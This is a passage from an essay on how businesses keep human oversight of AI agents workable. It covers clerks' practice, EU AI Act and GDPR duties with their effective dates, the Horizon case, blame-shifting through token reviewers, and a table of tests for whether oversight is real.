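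Interviews can't show how many errors the developers missed or whether their skills had declined. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers were also unusually well prepared. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect oversight to be harder for people with less experience, a group that would include most end users.

A firm can help its clerks stay in practice by having them process some ordinary invoices by hand. Fifty a month at five minutes each would take a clerk about four hours. New staff probably need many more, including some old exceptions with known answers. If the clerk decides before seeing the software's answer, the firm also gets an independent check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes rotating people between tasks and teaching them to recognise fatigue. There is no good evidence yet for any of these measures from business users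 who supervise AI agents.

### What the law requires

European law already contains much of this list, but most of these requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The organisations must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it appears to pose a serious risk.

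Both articles were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that, partly because the technical standards that developers need for compliance were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The annex covers employment, education and credit assessment, among other uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will therefore apply to software that ranks job applicants from December 2027, but the annex does not list matching invoices, ordering car parts or discounting coats.

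One duty towards staff already applies, including for ordinary business uses of AI. Employers must take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it. Until July 2026 they had to ensure that these staff understood it sufficiently, but the EU relaxed this duty because it considered it too burdensome, especially for smaller firms.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is older and covers any software, with or without AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025)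 explains that the person who intervenes needs the competence and authority to change the result.

Adding a token human reviewer does not necessarily exempt a firm from Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reports that a member-state draft dropped the plan to weaken Article 22. Negotiations were continuing in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

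| Duty | In force in December 2026 | Invoices from companies | Ranking of job applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff's understanding of AI (AI Act, Article 4) | Yes | Yes, if the software uses AI | Yes |
| Design the system for oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | No | No | From December 2027 |
| Appoint competent, trained overseers with authority (AI Act, Article 26) | No | No | From December 2027 |
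| Limits on fully automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Yes | No | Yes, if the software rejects people by itself |

These rules would have left large gaps in the Horizon case. Horizon was conventional accounting software, so the AI Act would probably not have covered it. For most processes in an accounts department, the firm still chooses whether to give reviewers authority, records and time.

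### Can oversight shift the blame?

Critics argue that requiring a human overseer can make things worse. An organisation may appoint somebody who has too little time or information to catch the software's mistakes. The mistakes still get through, but managers can now blame the overseer, and the appearance of a safeguard makes it easier to keep using weak software.

Each step has some support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to audit, review and double-check an AI system's work, although the tools for doing so are almost entirely missing. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly complain that laws and official guidance assume oversight is feasible without examining what it involves. Horizon shows who can end up bearing the consequences, although there the blame came through contracts and prosecutions, not through a law on oversight.

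An organisation may also gain trust by adding a human reviewer to an automated process, even if the reviewer changes no decisions. Yurrita and colleagues described a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals to 223 people. Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when it included a human alongside the software, although they had no evidence that the human would catch any mistakes. Earlier studies found no such difference in perceived fairness, so the effect is uncertain.

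This objection is an argument against untested oversight. The conditions are specific enough for a firm to check, as in this table for an accounts department.

| What the clerk needs | Test | Sign of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to stop a payment | The clerk tries to halt a harmless test payment | The payment goes out anyway |
| Access to records | The clerk looks for the causes of ten old disputes | Only the software supplier can find them |
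| Time | The manager compares the hours needed with the hours available | The clerk can keep up only by skimming |
| Skill | The firm measures the detection rate with seeded errors | Most errors get through |
| Safety in reporting | An auditor follows up the last ten error reports | People paid for errors they had reported, or got no answer |

I find the reply convincing only if failing a test has consequences.

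If clerks recognise only 14 per cent of dangerous requests, as the paid testers of Claude Code did, a firm can't count their approval as a safeguard. It has to improve the conditions for review, add another check or stop automating that decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum detection rate, and the standards that might define one are late.

Tests also make it easier to assign responsibility fairly. A clerk should answer for ignoring a clear mismatch if they had the time and records to see it. The manager who set aside 40 hours for 83 hours of work should answer for the errors clerks missed because they had to skim. The supplier should answer for a fault it knew about and did not disclose.
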